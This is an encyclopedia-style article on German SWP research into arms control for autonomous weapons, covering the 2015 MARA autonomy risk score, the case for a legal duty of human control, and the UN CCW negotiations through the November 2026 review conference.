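# German SWP research on arms control for autonomous weapons and military AI

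## The institute, its researchers and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), in English the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, is a research institute in Berlin that advises the German government and parliament (the Bundestag) on foreign and security policy. Between 2015 and 2022 a few of its researchers, at first Marcel Dickow and Anja Dahlmann, published a series of papers on how states could regulate autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. They first tried to measure how autonomous a weapon is, then argued that the law should require human control, and finally asked where states could still agree on rules.

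The papers appeared during talks in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to work out an "instrument" on these weapons within two years, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

### A state-funded institute

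SWP is a foundation under German civil law. According to SWP's *Legal Status*, its purpose is to do research "in consultation with the German Bundestag and the German government" and to offer independent policy advice based on that research. It also advises decision-makers in the European Union, NATO and the United Nations, according to its profile, *German Institute for International and Security Affairs*.

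The institute's supervisory body, the Council, has close ties to the state. The head of the Federal Chancellery, the German chancellor's office, is one of its two deputy presidents, and the parliamentary groups in the Bundestag nominate some of its members. Its members also include academics, businesspeople and public figures. According to SWP's *Organs of the Trust*, the Council appoints the institute's management and approves the broad outlines of its research, but must also guarantee its independence.

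Most of SWP's money comes from an annual grant that the Bundestag approves from the Chancellery's budget. The grant pays for all of the institute's core activities and rose from €12.5 million in 2015 to €18.6 million in 2024, according to figures SWP publishes. Outside funding for particular projects grew faster, from €2.15 million to €5.4 million, and its share of the combined total rose from about a seventh to more than a fifth. The institute sets its own research agenda and accepts no commissions.

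The Federal Foreign Office, listed in SWP's *Sponsors and Funding Institutions*, is the most relevant outside funder of the institute's work on autonomous weapons. In *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems* (2015), Dickow, Dahlmann and colleagues acknowledge its financial support and add that their opinions are not the ministry's official position. The Foreign Office also paid for an international expert panel that SWP coordinated. The ministry takes part in the Geneva talks on Germany's behalf, so it was funding research on a question it was negotiating. That is a reason to read the papers with some care, but it is not evidence that the ministry steered them. The longest of them, from 2019, contains the criticism that the government has yet to explain what it means by "human control", which it was asking other states to accept.

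The papers also differ in how much checking they went through. SWP reviews its long studies, the Research Papers, in two stages. A colleague, normally from a different research division, writes an assessment, and then the director or another member of the executive board decides whether the study can go to the editors. Only the director of research reviews the short papers, which appear as SWP Comments in English and SWP-Aktuell in German. Instead of using footnotes, their authors disclose their sources to an in-house fact-checker, who checks the statements against them. The research divisions put working papers online without any review by the institute.

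The 2015 paper is a working paper and the 2019 one is a Research Paper, so the later text is the better guide to the institute's considered view. SWP reviewed it internally in two stages, which is a real check on argument and evidence but not the same as an academic journal's anonymous outside review.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The working definition in these papers comes from the US Department of Defense, which in 2012 described autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Dahlmann and Dickow 2019) uses nearly the same definition. UN documents use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions". A weapon that flies, steers and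 avoids obstacles by itself is not autonomous in this sense if a person picks the target and orders the attack.

The definition covers weapons such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. A missile may leave the crew only seconds to react, so in automatic mode the gun tracks the incoming object, classifies it as a threat and fires without waiting for an order. The machine therefore performs both critical functions. Armed forces have used weapons of this kind for decades.

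Yet Dickow and colleagues wrote in 2015 that autonomous weapons "as such are not yet in existence". The two statements are consistent only because they were thinking of something narrower than their definition, namely mobile weapons that move through open and changing surroundings for long periods and select people or objects to attack on their own. Phalanx is fixed to its mount and is meant to shoot down objects, not find people. Dahlmann and Dickow make a similar distinction, writing that air defence already works on the autonomous principle, but in simple and clearly structured environments.

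A treaty ban that followed the plain wording would cover defensive guns that navies have relied on for a generation, and few governments would sign it. A ban on weapons in "complex" environments would exclude those guns, but the treaty would have to define which environments count as complex.

Dahlmann and Dickow point out that the decision to kill and the act of killing can take place in different parts of a larger network, which engineers call a system of systems. One machine might supply the images, software elsewhere might propose the target, and another device might fire. The critical functions are therefore difficult to apply, because they suggest a single robot that chooses and shoots. In a network, it becomes hard to tell which part, or which person, was responsible for what.

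Assistance systems, which filter sensor data and offer an operator a few options, complicate matters further. The operator still makes the choice, so formally no machine has taken over a critical function. But the software has already determined what the operator sees, and the operator may be unable to reconstruct how it arrived at the options. For this reason the two authors prefer, at the technical level, the term "weapon systems with autonomous functions". They focus on which human tasks the machine supports or replaces.

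### The researchers and their papers

Marcel Dickow headed SWP's International Security Division when the first paper came out in December 2015, and still did in 2019. Anja Dahlmann, a political scientist trained in Göttingen, was a research assistant in 2015 and an associate in the same division by 2019. They wrote the 2015 paper with Christian Alwardt of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH), Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University in Munich, and Niklas Schörnig of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt. The Hamburg and Frankfurt institutes also published it in their own working paper series, so it was as much a joint product of German peace research as an SWP position.

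Dahlmann links the early papers to the later ones. In 2021 she wrote with Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan and Lydia Wachs, and Hoffberger-Pippan then continued writing on the subject with Vanessa Vohs and Paula Köhler. By May 2023 Dahlmann had moved to the IFSH in Hamburg.

The main publications, in order:

- **2015:** Dickow and colleagues propose MARA, a formula that scores a weapon's autonomy and military capability together.
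- **2018:** In a short comment, Dickow and Daniel Jacob take up the global debate on artificial intelligence and what German foreign policy could do in it.
- **2019:** Dahlmann and Dickow call human control indispensable and urge the German government to define it.
- **2021:** Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, find that states agree on the concept of human control but not on how to put it into practice.
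- **2022:** Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler look for ways forward with the Geneva talks close to failure.

Much of the thinking between the first and last of these papers took place in the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), which SWP coordinated with Foreign Office money. The panel brought researchers together to work out what a regulation could contain, and the later SWP papers' understanding of human control came from it. Dahlmann was its principal researcher and followed the UN debate closely in that role, according to her European Leadership Network profile, *Anja Dahlmann*. Besides observing the talks, SWP's researchers were thus among the experts who tried to give negotiators usable terms.

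### The talks in Geneva

The CCW took up autonomous weapons on 15 November 2013, when its member states decided to hold an informal meeting of experts. The meeting took place over four days in May 2014, and a second followed in April 2015. Dickow and colleagues recorded at the time that some governments wanted a ban, while Israel and the United States preferred to invest in more research before deciding. France and the United Kingdom declared that they would not pursue such weapons, but did not support a ban either. No member state had said it was actively seeking them. The most campaigners could hope for was a sixth protocol to the convention, prohibiting the development and use of autonomous weapons.

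In 2017 a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts, replaced the informal meetings. In 2019 the states adopted eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The principles are not binding and do not specify how much a human must know or do before an attack.

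The expert group, like the convention as a whole, works by consensus, so any one of the 128 member states can stop a decision. The rule appeals to supporters of a treaty because it keeps the main military powers in the talks and means they would have accepted any agreed text. But it also lets a government that wants no rules block them by withholding its agreement. The convention's sixth review conference, one of the meetings members hold every five years to take stock, ended on 17 December 2021 without a conclusive agreement (Klare 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*). In March 2022, within weeks of invading Ukraine, Russia boycotted the expert group's session.

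The group's most recent mandate ran out in 2026. At the start of its last year, the states' task was to agree on a non-binding text that might prepare later negotiations, according to Le Poidevin (2026) in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. They finished in the early hours of 5 September with a report that Human Rights Watch called "significantly watered down" in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). A record number of states nonetheless supported negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch also pointed to growing reports of the weapons' use on the battlefield.

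That left the decision to the seventh review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reported for Reuters that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates spent most of the rest of the week negotiating the choice of a few words.

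Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, gives the most detailed account of that bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states would have accepted a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening every operative part of the text was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed able to explain, then a plain protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

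These changes in wording matter because a mandate to negotiate a protocol commits states to working on a treaty text. An "instrument" that they "elaborate, by consensus" could still become a protocol, but it could equally become a political declaration, a joint statement that commits governments politically but not legally.

Russia's and the United States' shares of responsibility for this are less certain than Løvold's title suggests. The objections he reports from the final night are Russian, and Farge also attributes the weaker outcome to Russia's opposition. But Løvold holds both countries responsible for the more gradual weakening of the text in September and again during the conference week.

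The chair, Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. He said in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) that the 128 states will start drafting an instrument over the next two years. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Farge it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". As of early December 2026, the talks have a timetable but no agreed legal form, and the consensus rule still applies. Some observers and former military officers want states to consider a separate process outside the convention, where a single government could not block the text. Such a process could move faster, but the states that opposed binding rules in Geneva could decline to join.

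## Measuring autonomy: the 2015 risk score

By 2015 campaigners had proposed "meaningful human control" as the dividing line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons, but its meaning was still unclear. Dickow and colleagues developed the Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) to try to draw that line with a numerical score. They saw little use in sorting weapons into "automatic" and "autonomous", because most modern weapons already contain some assistance software. If autonomy is a matter of degree, weapons can be scored and ranked by it, and governments can agree on a maximum score.

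The score measures risk, which the five researchers define as a combination of how little control humans keep over the weapon and how much military power it has, since both can affect international stability.

### The formula

An assessor rates the weapon from 1 to 10 on fourteen characteristics, which fall into five groups:

- physical characteristics: range, time in operation without maintenance, and speed
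- armament: the range of the weapon carried, its lethal radius, and how often it can fire before someone has to rearm it
- human relevance: a single characteristic, the degree of human control
- information processing: how much of its surroundings the sensors cover, how many kinds of sensor there are, how well the machine interacts with its environment when it navigates, and how abstract an order it can carry out
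- exposure to hacking: the distance from which an attacker could reach the communication link, how widely the link radiates, and how good the encryption is

On the scale for human control, a high score means little control. A machine steered from a remote cockpit scores 1. At 5, the machine recognises a target, while a human chooses it, sets priorities and attacks. At 8, the machine does all of this and the human has a veto. At 9, the human can only abort the whole mission, and at 10 there is no human control.

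The score for abstraction of orders works similarly. A weapon that attacks indiscriminately scores 1, and one that hits only what a human has marked, for instance with a laser, scores 2. A weapon that can tell friend from foe scores 4. One that picks out targets by their behaviour and ranks them by strategic importance would score 10.

The formula adds up all fourteen scores and then counts three of them again:

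MARA = S + n × (H + E + M)

*S* is the sum of all fourteen scores, *H* is human control, *E* is interaction with the environment and *M* is the abstraction of mission goals. The factor *n* sets how much extra weight these three autonomy scores receive. The authors recommend *n* = 1, which counts them double and makes the highest possible total 140 + 30 = 170.

The MQ-9 Reaper, for example, a remotely piloted American drone that armed forces use for air support and targeted killings, scores 72 points, or 42.4% of the maximum. It gets 17 points for physical characteristics, 13 for armament, 2 for human control, 14 for information processing and 19 for exposure, 65 in all. Its three autonomy scores of 2, 3 and 2 add the other 7.

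The authors compare it with a future carrier-based combat drone, projected from the US Navy's UCLASS programme. They assumed that the drone would find and attack targets by itself on fairly abstract orders. Its fourteen scores add up to 87, and its autonomy scores of 8, 7 and 5 add another 20, for a total of 107 points, or 62.9%. The two aircraft differ by only three points in physical characteristics and armament combined, and not at all in total exposure. As the formula's designers intended, the other 32 points of the gap come from human control and information processing, including the extra weight.

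### Eleven cases and a threshold

Dickow and colleagues scored eleven cases. They included the landmine and the piloted Eurofighter, which are outside the debate on autonomous weapons, to check whether the results looked plausible. The robot insect is a hypothetical tiny flying machine that enters closed spaces and poisons a person. They modelled it mostly on a call for ideas from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

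| Weapon | Human control score (10 = none) | Points | Share of 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLASS, projected carrier drone | 8 | 107 | 62.9% |
| Robot insects, swarm of 50 | 9 | 101 | 59.4% |
| Robot insect, single | 9 | 90 | 52.9% |
| Eurofighter, piloted fighter jet | 1 | 83 | 48.8% |
| CARACaS, swarm of ten armed boats | 8 | 81 | 47.6% |
| Harpy, Israeli anti-radar weapon | 9 | 80 | 47.1% |
| Reaper, remotely piloted drone | 2 | 72 | 42.4% |
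| Guardium, Israeli ground vehicle | 3 | 70 | 41.2% |
| CARACaS, single armed boat | 4 | 66 | 38.8% |
| Phalanx, ship's defensive gun | 9 | 61 | 35.9% |
| Antipersonnel mine | 10 | 42 | 24.7% |

As a starting point for discussion, the authors propose a closer look at whether states should regulate any weapon that scores 50% or more. They call this threshold "as simple as it is arbitrary". Only the projected carrier drone and the two versions of the robot insect reach it, and none of them was in service.

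Some of the results are useful. Guardium's maker advertised it as fully autonomous, but the authors assumed that humans still controlled its weapons, and it scored well below the threshold. The results for CARACaS, a US Navy control module that can turn almost any boat into an unmanned one, show an effect of swarming that assessing a single boat would miss. One boat scored 66, while ten boats coordinating themselves scored 81, because the authors assumed less human control, better interaction with the surroundings and more targets attacked at once.

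### What the score measures

The table's second column hardly matches its last. Harpy circles until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the transmitter without anyone confirming the target. Yet it ranks below the Eurofighter, which has a pilot on board. Phalanx, which fires without an order, ranks below the Reaper, whose crew steers it and marks its targets.

This is because of the weights. Human control, even counted twice, can supply at most 20 of the 170 points. If the projected carrier drone kept all its capabilities but a pilot in a remote cockpit took full control of it, its human control score would fall from 8 to 1. That would remove 14 points and leave 93, or 54.7%, which is still over the threshold.

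Because the formula adds up the points for each characteristic, a lower score on one can also offset a higher score on an unrelated one. Replacing the best encryption with none adds nine points, while replacing a human who chooses and attacks each target with one who can only abort the mission adds eight. A government that had to bring a weapon's score below an agreed maximum could therefore improve the encryption without increasing human control over targeting.

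Raising *n* helps only partly. With the paper's own values, Harpy overtakes the Eurofighter at *n* = 2, and Phalanx overtakes the Reaper at *n* = 3, but neither Harpy nor Phalanx reaches 50% however high *n* goes. Both navigate and recognise targets by simple means, so they score 3 or less on the other two autonomy characteristics, which pulls the total down. The formula's autonomy score largely measures technical sophistication, so a crude weapon that nobody controls will always score low, as the landmine does.

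The authors anticipated much of this. They do not consider the Eurofighter's score meaningful, because the aircraft has a pilot, and note that it would rise far above 50% if the jet flew without constant human control. They say the landmine's low score does not make it harmless, since states banned it "for good reasons". Their definition of risk also supports ranking the Reaper above Phalanx. The Reaper can carry missiles some 3,000 kilometres, while Phalanx sits on a ship and shoots at what comes close, so it is reasonable to consider the drone the greater danger to international stability. This is a fair defence of the ranking, but it weakens the case for the threshold, because a cap on the total score would limit military power and sophistication as well as autonomy, which was the subject most governments had come to Geneva to discuss.

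The authors acknowledge that their values are estimates, because many technical details are classified. They discussed the estimates with other experts and sometimes derived them from similar weapons. They offer MARA mainly as a framework into which others can enter better figures. They write that eleven cases are too few for firm conclusions and that numbers cannot replace political will or negotiation. They consider where to set the maximum a political choice.

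Their case that the test worked is less convincing. They find the ranking plausible because it fits one's impression of each weapon's technical sophistication. They find the threshold plausible because no weapon in service crosses it, which agrees with the common view that autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Both arguments persuade only readers who already think that Harpy and Phalanx are not autonomous weapons.

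The paper also contains small errors, none of which changes the ranking. The summary mentions fifteen characteristics, but the main text and the annex have fourteen. The text equates 50% with 90 points, although half of 170 is 85. The landmine scores 42 of 170 points, which is 24.7%; the paper gives this figure in one place and 27.71% in another. One table swaps the sizes of the two swarms.

### From degrees to functions

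Dahlmann returned to the subject in 2017 with a chapter on quantitative indicators, *Getting a Grasp of LAWS?*, in a volume edited by the Foreign Office. In *Regulating Autonomous Weapons*, a talk to hackers at the Chaos Communication Congress, she still described a "gradual decline of human control" over weapons but offered no way to measure it. When a listener asked whether states could simply ban autonomous weapons along with landmines, she answered that the two raised different problems and that she would rather not define autonomy.

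In their 2019 study, Dahlmann and Dickow stopped grading autonomy by degrees and looked at a machine's functions instead. They wrote that it was "completely unclear" how anyone could define individual degrees of autonomy and what would follow from them. They still cite MARA when they discuss arms races and escalation, and suggest that the parts of the score that describe military power (a weapon's range, speed, operating time and armament) could help to show those risks.

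Dickow (2019) put the objection most plainly in *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Sitzung des Unterausschusses Rüstungskontrolle, Nichtverbreitung und Rüstungskontrolle*, his statement before the Bundestag's subcommittee on arms control on 6 November 2019. He argued that defining degrees of autonomy by technical parameters is no more useful than separating automation from autonomy. Nobody can foresee how engineers will build autonomous functions, so technical definitions always risk becoming outdated quickly. He concluded that regulation should focus on the role of the human, the approach that became the institute's standard.

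The 2015 scales partly support his view. They explain a score of 6 for interaction with the environment by referring to the Google car, so a reader ten years later has to know what that car could do at the time. The scale for human control has dated much less, because it describes who recognises, chooses and attacks the target and mentions no particular technology apart from the controls at its lower end. It is also the part of MARA closest to what Dickow recommended in 2019. Human control, the idea that replaced the score, was already one of MARA's fourteen characteristics.

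Software creates a further difficulty because, as Dahlmann and Dickow note, an update could fairly easily make an existing weapon more autonomous. Its score would then change, but inspectors could not determine the new score by examining the hardware. A paper published by Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy (BAKS) goes further and concludes that autonomy does not define a separate category of weapons. Armed forces can retrofit old systems with AI, and new remotely controlled ones will almost certainly have optional autonomous modes, so it will not be clear how autonomous a given weapon is. If that is right, it counts against both a maximum score and a treaty that defines autonomous weapons by how they are built.

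### Risk assessment without a total

Two more recent proposals for assessing these weapons avoid giving the machine a single score. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, propose assessing individual capabilities. They argue that classifying a weapon as autonomous does not establish whether it is a problem. Few people object to a robot that plans its own path, but facial recognition that picks out human targets is deeply controversial. Software that only advises a commander may fall outside every definition of an autonomous weapon and still lead to many more civilian deaths.

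They propose a public international database that would list, for each capability, what it does, its possible uses, the programming techniques behind it and the known risks. Developers would keep a second, more detailed and mostly confidential database for each weapon. It would record what could go wrong at every stage, from design and purchase to testing, training and use, and what the people responsible at each stage must watch for. They model this on aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through the aircraft's whole life.

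Facial recognition is the worked example. The database entry for a weapon that uses it would list the risks of false matches and of attacks on people whom no human has checked. It would also cover whether the software can tell that someone is wounded or surrendering, and how it behaves when combined with other functions, such as a drone's navigation. MARA cannot address such questions because it adds up characteristics one by one. But a database would not give negotiators a threshold to agree on, and outsiders could not check the confidential part.

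Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, keep the idea of a threshold but apply it to a particular weapon in a particular situation, using a framework borrowed from climate research. The hazard includes items from MARA, such as the level of autonomy, payload and range. They also consider who and what is within reach, how vulnerable those people and things are, and which safeguards exist, such as remote shutdown or geographical limits. Phalanx has the same MARA score everywhere, but under this scheme its rating could be higher near a busy harbour than on the open sea.

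The assessor then uses a grid of severity and likelihood to rate each possible harm from negligible to extreme. Weak evidence counts against the weapon, so assessors could, for example, treat a chance of hitting the wrong target estimated at below 20% from poor data like a better-founded estimate of 20 to 40%. Finally, a forum of governments, armed forces, humanitarian organisations and others would weigh the risk against the military benefit and decide how much risk is tolerable.

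For that last step, Blanchard and colleagues offer a formula from legal theory that weighs how severely a weapon interferes with a principle, such as the protection of civilians, against the importance of the interest it serves. They choose not to put numbers into the formula because there is no consensus on the risk levels and any values could seem arbitrary. They also concede that the grid depends on judgement, so two authorities could rate the same weapon differently. Their method accounts for the circumstances of use, which MARA left out, but states would still have to agree on how much risk they accept.

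## Human control as the legal standard

After abandoning the grading of machines, SWP's researchers proposed that the law should set out what people must know and be able to do when they use a weapon, whatever its design. Dahlmann and colleagues suggested a general duty of human control within the CCW, with the details left to non-binding documents such as collections of good practice. The duty would also bar states from using any weapon that left people without sufficient control.

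### Why not ban a type of machine

The best argument for this approach is an example that iPRAW put to the expert group. Two weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The first shoots down incoming munitions, and the second also fires back at the place they came from. A treaty that defined autonomous weapons by function would have to treat them alike. But return fire can kill people near the launcher, so before the second weapon fires back, someone must find out what is there and judge whether an attack is lawful. For the first weapon, iPRAW thought suitable design and continued supervision after activation could be enough.

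States could ban cluster munitions by describing the object, but Dahlmann and colleagues point out that autonomous functions have no fixed form or technology to describe. A rule about the human role avoids this problem. It also covers the defensive guns on warships without a list of exemptions, since a navy can keep using them wherever its crews have enough control. However, such a rule requires someone to define how much control is enough.

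### Six steps and two requirements

The researchers tie control to the targeting cycle, the sequence of steps in a military attack. Dahlmann and Dickow describe the US version for targets that forces select during an operation:

1. Find: search designated areas for targets that meet initial criteria.
2. Fix: identify, locate, classify and prioritise the target.
3. Track: follow it continuously.
4. Target: decide what effect the attack should have, plan it and obtain legal approval.
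5. Engage: strike with the approved weapon.
6. Assess: review the effects.

In his statement to the Bundestag's subcommittee, Dickow extended the Red Cross's idea of critical functions to all six steps of the cycle, because each directly affects the use of force. Even software that only finds and classifies objects determines the options a commander has at step four. He suggested one possible minimum rule, that a weapon must not complete certain steps without human intervention. This would prevent it from running through the whole cycle alone, especially at a speed no person can follow.

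Under iPRAW's definition, which builds on the Red Cross's work, at least one human must understand the situation at those steps and be able to intervene. The weapon's design must make both possible ("control by design"), and the armed forces' procedures must ensure both during an operation ("control in use").

| | By design | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation | The interface shows the surroundings and the weapon's condition, and lets the operator see why it produced a result | The operator keeps checking whether the legal judgement made before the attack still holds |
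| Ability to intervene | When something fails, the weapon stops using force at once and shows what the operator has to do | Procedures give the operator the authority and time to stop or change the attack |

According to iPRAW, the operator must watch the surroundings because civilians may enter the area, or a fighter may surrender or be wounded. Watching the weapon itself can reveal a malfunction or hacking before it causes a disaster. The operator need not understand the software's code. In an August 2019 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2019) set similar conditions for supervising a weapon, but listed enough time to intervene as a separate condition. That condition is the hardest to meet for a gun that must react within seconds.

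### The legal, moral and military reasons

No treaty yet requires human control over weapons. Dahlmann and colleagues derive the duty indirectly from three principles of international humanitarian law. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and strike only military targets. Under proportionality, the expected military advantage must outweigh the expected harm to civilians. The principle of precautions obliges attackers, among other things, to break off an attack when the target turns out not to be military.

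All three depend on circumstances. Whether destroying a bridge justifies the danger to people living beside it depends on what the enemy is about to use it for, which can change within an hour. Dahlmann and Dickow argue first that engineers have found no way to translate such abstract legal terms into rules for a machine, except perhaps in simple surroundings without people. Even there, an opponent can change tactics and make the assumptions behind the rules wrong. This argument is weaker now than in 2019 because it depends on what machines can do, and software has become much better at interpreting images and language.

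They also argue that the law addresses human beings, so a person must make the legal decision even if a machine could calculate the right answer. According to Dickow, a commander does not meet this requirement just by switching the weapon on. The duty to take precautions includes continuing to check an attack while it is under way, so human control "cannot end with the activation" of the weapon.

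Dahlmann and Dickow argue that autonomous weapons violate the human dignity of the people they attack, soldiers as well as civilians. A robot does not understand what it means to kill, so it treats its target as only a data point, an object. Better technology, in their view, cannot change this. Dahlmann and colleagues add that the decision to kill should weigh on somebody's conscience.

This argument is hard to limit to autonomous weapons. An artillery crew firing at coordinates may know nothing about the people there, and its shell has no more understanding than a robot. Defenders of the argument would have to reply that the crew can still reflect on the fact that it is killing people, so the human decision is what matters morally. The argument also barely applies to shooting down a missile, where no person is the target.

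The third reason is security. Dahlmann and Dickow expect weapons with more autonomy to act faster and, where they rely on learning algorithms, less predictably. In a crisis, people might then be unable to correct a machine's mistake before the other side responded to it. Requiring human control at certain steps of the targeting cycle would slow the exchange. Dahlmann and colleagues note that commanders also have an interest in human control, since a weapon that unexpectedly escalates a conflict can defeat the mission's purpose.

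### What the operator sees

Human operators may still have little control, so the 2019 study covers the filters in assistance systems at length. Armed forces need these filters because more sensors and larger swarms produce more information than people can absorb, but the choice of filter strongly affects the result. The two authors doubt that operators who cannot influence the filter have significant control, or that anyone can attribute the decision to them. They expect assistance systems to take over more decisions as the volume of data grows, turning operators into supervisors. Armed forces could respond by training soldiers better, recruiting more highly qualified people or moving difficult decisions up the chain of command.

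The campaign group Article 36, which coined the phrase "meaningful human control", holds that approving an attack on the basis of automatically filtered information is not enough. Critics object that military decision-makers already receive much of their information this way. Dahlmann and colleagues accept this but do not think it defeats the standard. They do not want to restrict technical support as such, but they worry that several harmless aids, combined with automated steps in target selection, can gradually remove human control without anyone having decided to give it up.

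During the war in Gaza, Israel's Lavender system generated tens of thousands of potential human targets, and operators often spent only twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The reported error rate was 10%. Lavender falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon because people authorised the strikes. But operators can hardly understand the situation after twenty seconds with a machine's recommendation, so the case supports Dickow's view that control must also cover the early steps of the targeting cycle.

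Training data raise a related problem. A learning system finds patterns in examples, and if those examples differ from the environment where armed forces use the system, its results become unpredictable. Civilian developers can collect data from the internet, but Dahlmann and Dickow point out that comparable data on combat are scarce. Developers can generate artificial data, but these reflect assumptions about the world and are least reliable for the unpredictable interactions of a real conflict. Dickow adds that even extensive testing cannot remove the uncertainty. An operator could therefore have a clear screen and a working stop button and still be unable to anticipate what the weapon will do. The 2019 study suggests that international rules might begin with the data, including how states acquire and use them.

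### Judgment, outcomes and command responsibility

The United States prefers the term "human judgment" to "human control". A 2012 Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment over the use of force. Dahlmann and colleagues explained in 2021 that the United States wants the commander's intention carried out effectively, and that autonomous functions may help with this while control through direct manual intervention may get in the way. The United States therefore focuses more on controlling effects, meaning that it checks what its strikes have done.

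The US position has barely changed since. In March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute, the US delegation explicitly rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argued that humanitarian law already requires judgement where it matters, that fixed standards would handicap forces fighting adversaries who ignore them, and that responsibility remains with people throughout.

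Part of this dispute is about the word "control", since SWP's researchers do not ask for manual steering either, only for some possibility of intervening. Both sides also think the right amount of human involvement varies with the situation. The Lieber Institute illustrates the American view with a counter-drone system under heavy threat, which may need less human input than a loitering munition in a city, and this example also fits the SWP researchers' view. They differ from Washington in wanting a minimum level of human involvement. iPRAW's two requirements would rule out using a weapon whose behaviour nobody on the staff understands, even if the commander acts in good faith.

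SWP answers the point about adversaries less fully. Dahlmann and colleagues concede that Germany would have to discuss how a duty of control would affect its defence against a more automated attacker. They add that legal and ethical limits, and the possibilities of arms control, would still matter.

Others would judge autonomy by its results. The Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, drew on lessons from American operations to recommend that the Geneva talks focus on outcomes instead of processes such as human control (CNA 2018). On this view, if a machine would harm fewer civilians than a soldier, requiring a soldier leads to more civilian deaths.

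Dickow replies that a lawful result is not sufficient, because legality also depends on how people reached the decision. He admits that humanitarian law does not explicitly prescribe how they must reach it, so his opponents can still dispute the point. iPRAW questions the factual claim. Precision normally means hitting a target that someone has already chosen, and the panel asked states for examples of autonomy improving the choice itself. It also argued that operators who receive more frequent updates can intervene sooner, so human control and precision may improve together.

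On the moral question, Dahlmann and colleagues cite German case law, under which better results cannot offset a violation of dignity. Anyone who accepts that view, and agrees that highly automated target selection violates dignity, would have to rule out autonomous weapons for the Bundeswehr. The argument is substantial in Germany, but it gives a government with a different legal tradition little reason to change its position.

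SWP responds better to some lawyers' argument that command responsibility already closes any accountability gap because commanders answer for every attack they order, whatever weapon they use. Dahlmann and colleagues reply that holding a commander responsible makes sense only if he or she could foresee the weapon's effects. Otherwise, the commander would be blamed without having had a fair chance to prevent the harm. Command responsibility therefore depends on human control, since a commander must understand both the weapon and the situation to foresee the effects.

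### The wording in 2026

The expert group's drafts combined the two terms. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The July 2026 draft report attached four specific measures to human judgement and control, which the ICRC (2026) welcomed as practical guidance. In a statement during the September session, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to keep the safeguards that allow only humans to change a weapon's targets and mission parameters and that ensure people can deactivate it.

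The final report still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch reports that states including Russia and the United States had much of what SWP's researchers consider necessary for such control removed from the text. The deletions included references to design and development, although half of iPRAW's definition of human control concerns design. They also included references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which commanders need in order to foresee what a weapon will do, and the mention of ethical considerations, where the dignity argument would naturally have fit.

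Türkiye then stated for the record that "control" and "human judgment" create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct control, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the closing day. SWP's researchers would accept that control need not be constant and direct. But reading the terms as adding no new legal standard removes most of the difference between their proposal and the American position, even though the word "control" is in the text.

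### Missiles at sea, fighters at a border

Dahlmann and colleagues argue that the amount of human control needed depends on three factors that affect one another: the limits set for the weapon, such as its targets and operating time; the surroundings of the target; and the interaction between human and machine. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, uses almost the same three factors. When the weapon's limits and the target's surroundings leave more room for unexpected events, people have to supervise the machine more closely. For example, a weapon that operates for days in a large area and may endanger civilians needs close supervision, so that people can respond to the unexpected and revise their legal judgements.

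The 2021 paper compares a weapon that intercepts missiles on the open sea with one that stops combatants from crossing a land border. The first targets missiles in short engagements where few civilians are likely to be nearby, so its crew can make most of the legal judgements before turning it on, then watch for changes such as an approaching airliner. The border weapon targets people, and it might encounter a refugee, a farmer, or a soldier who has just dropped his rifle. Nobody can settle those cases in advance, so someone needs to see the particular person and decide before the weapon fires.

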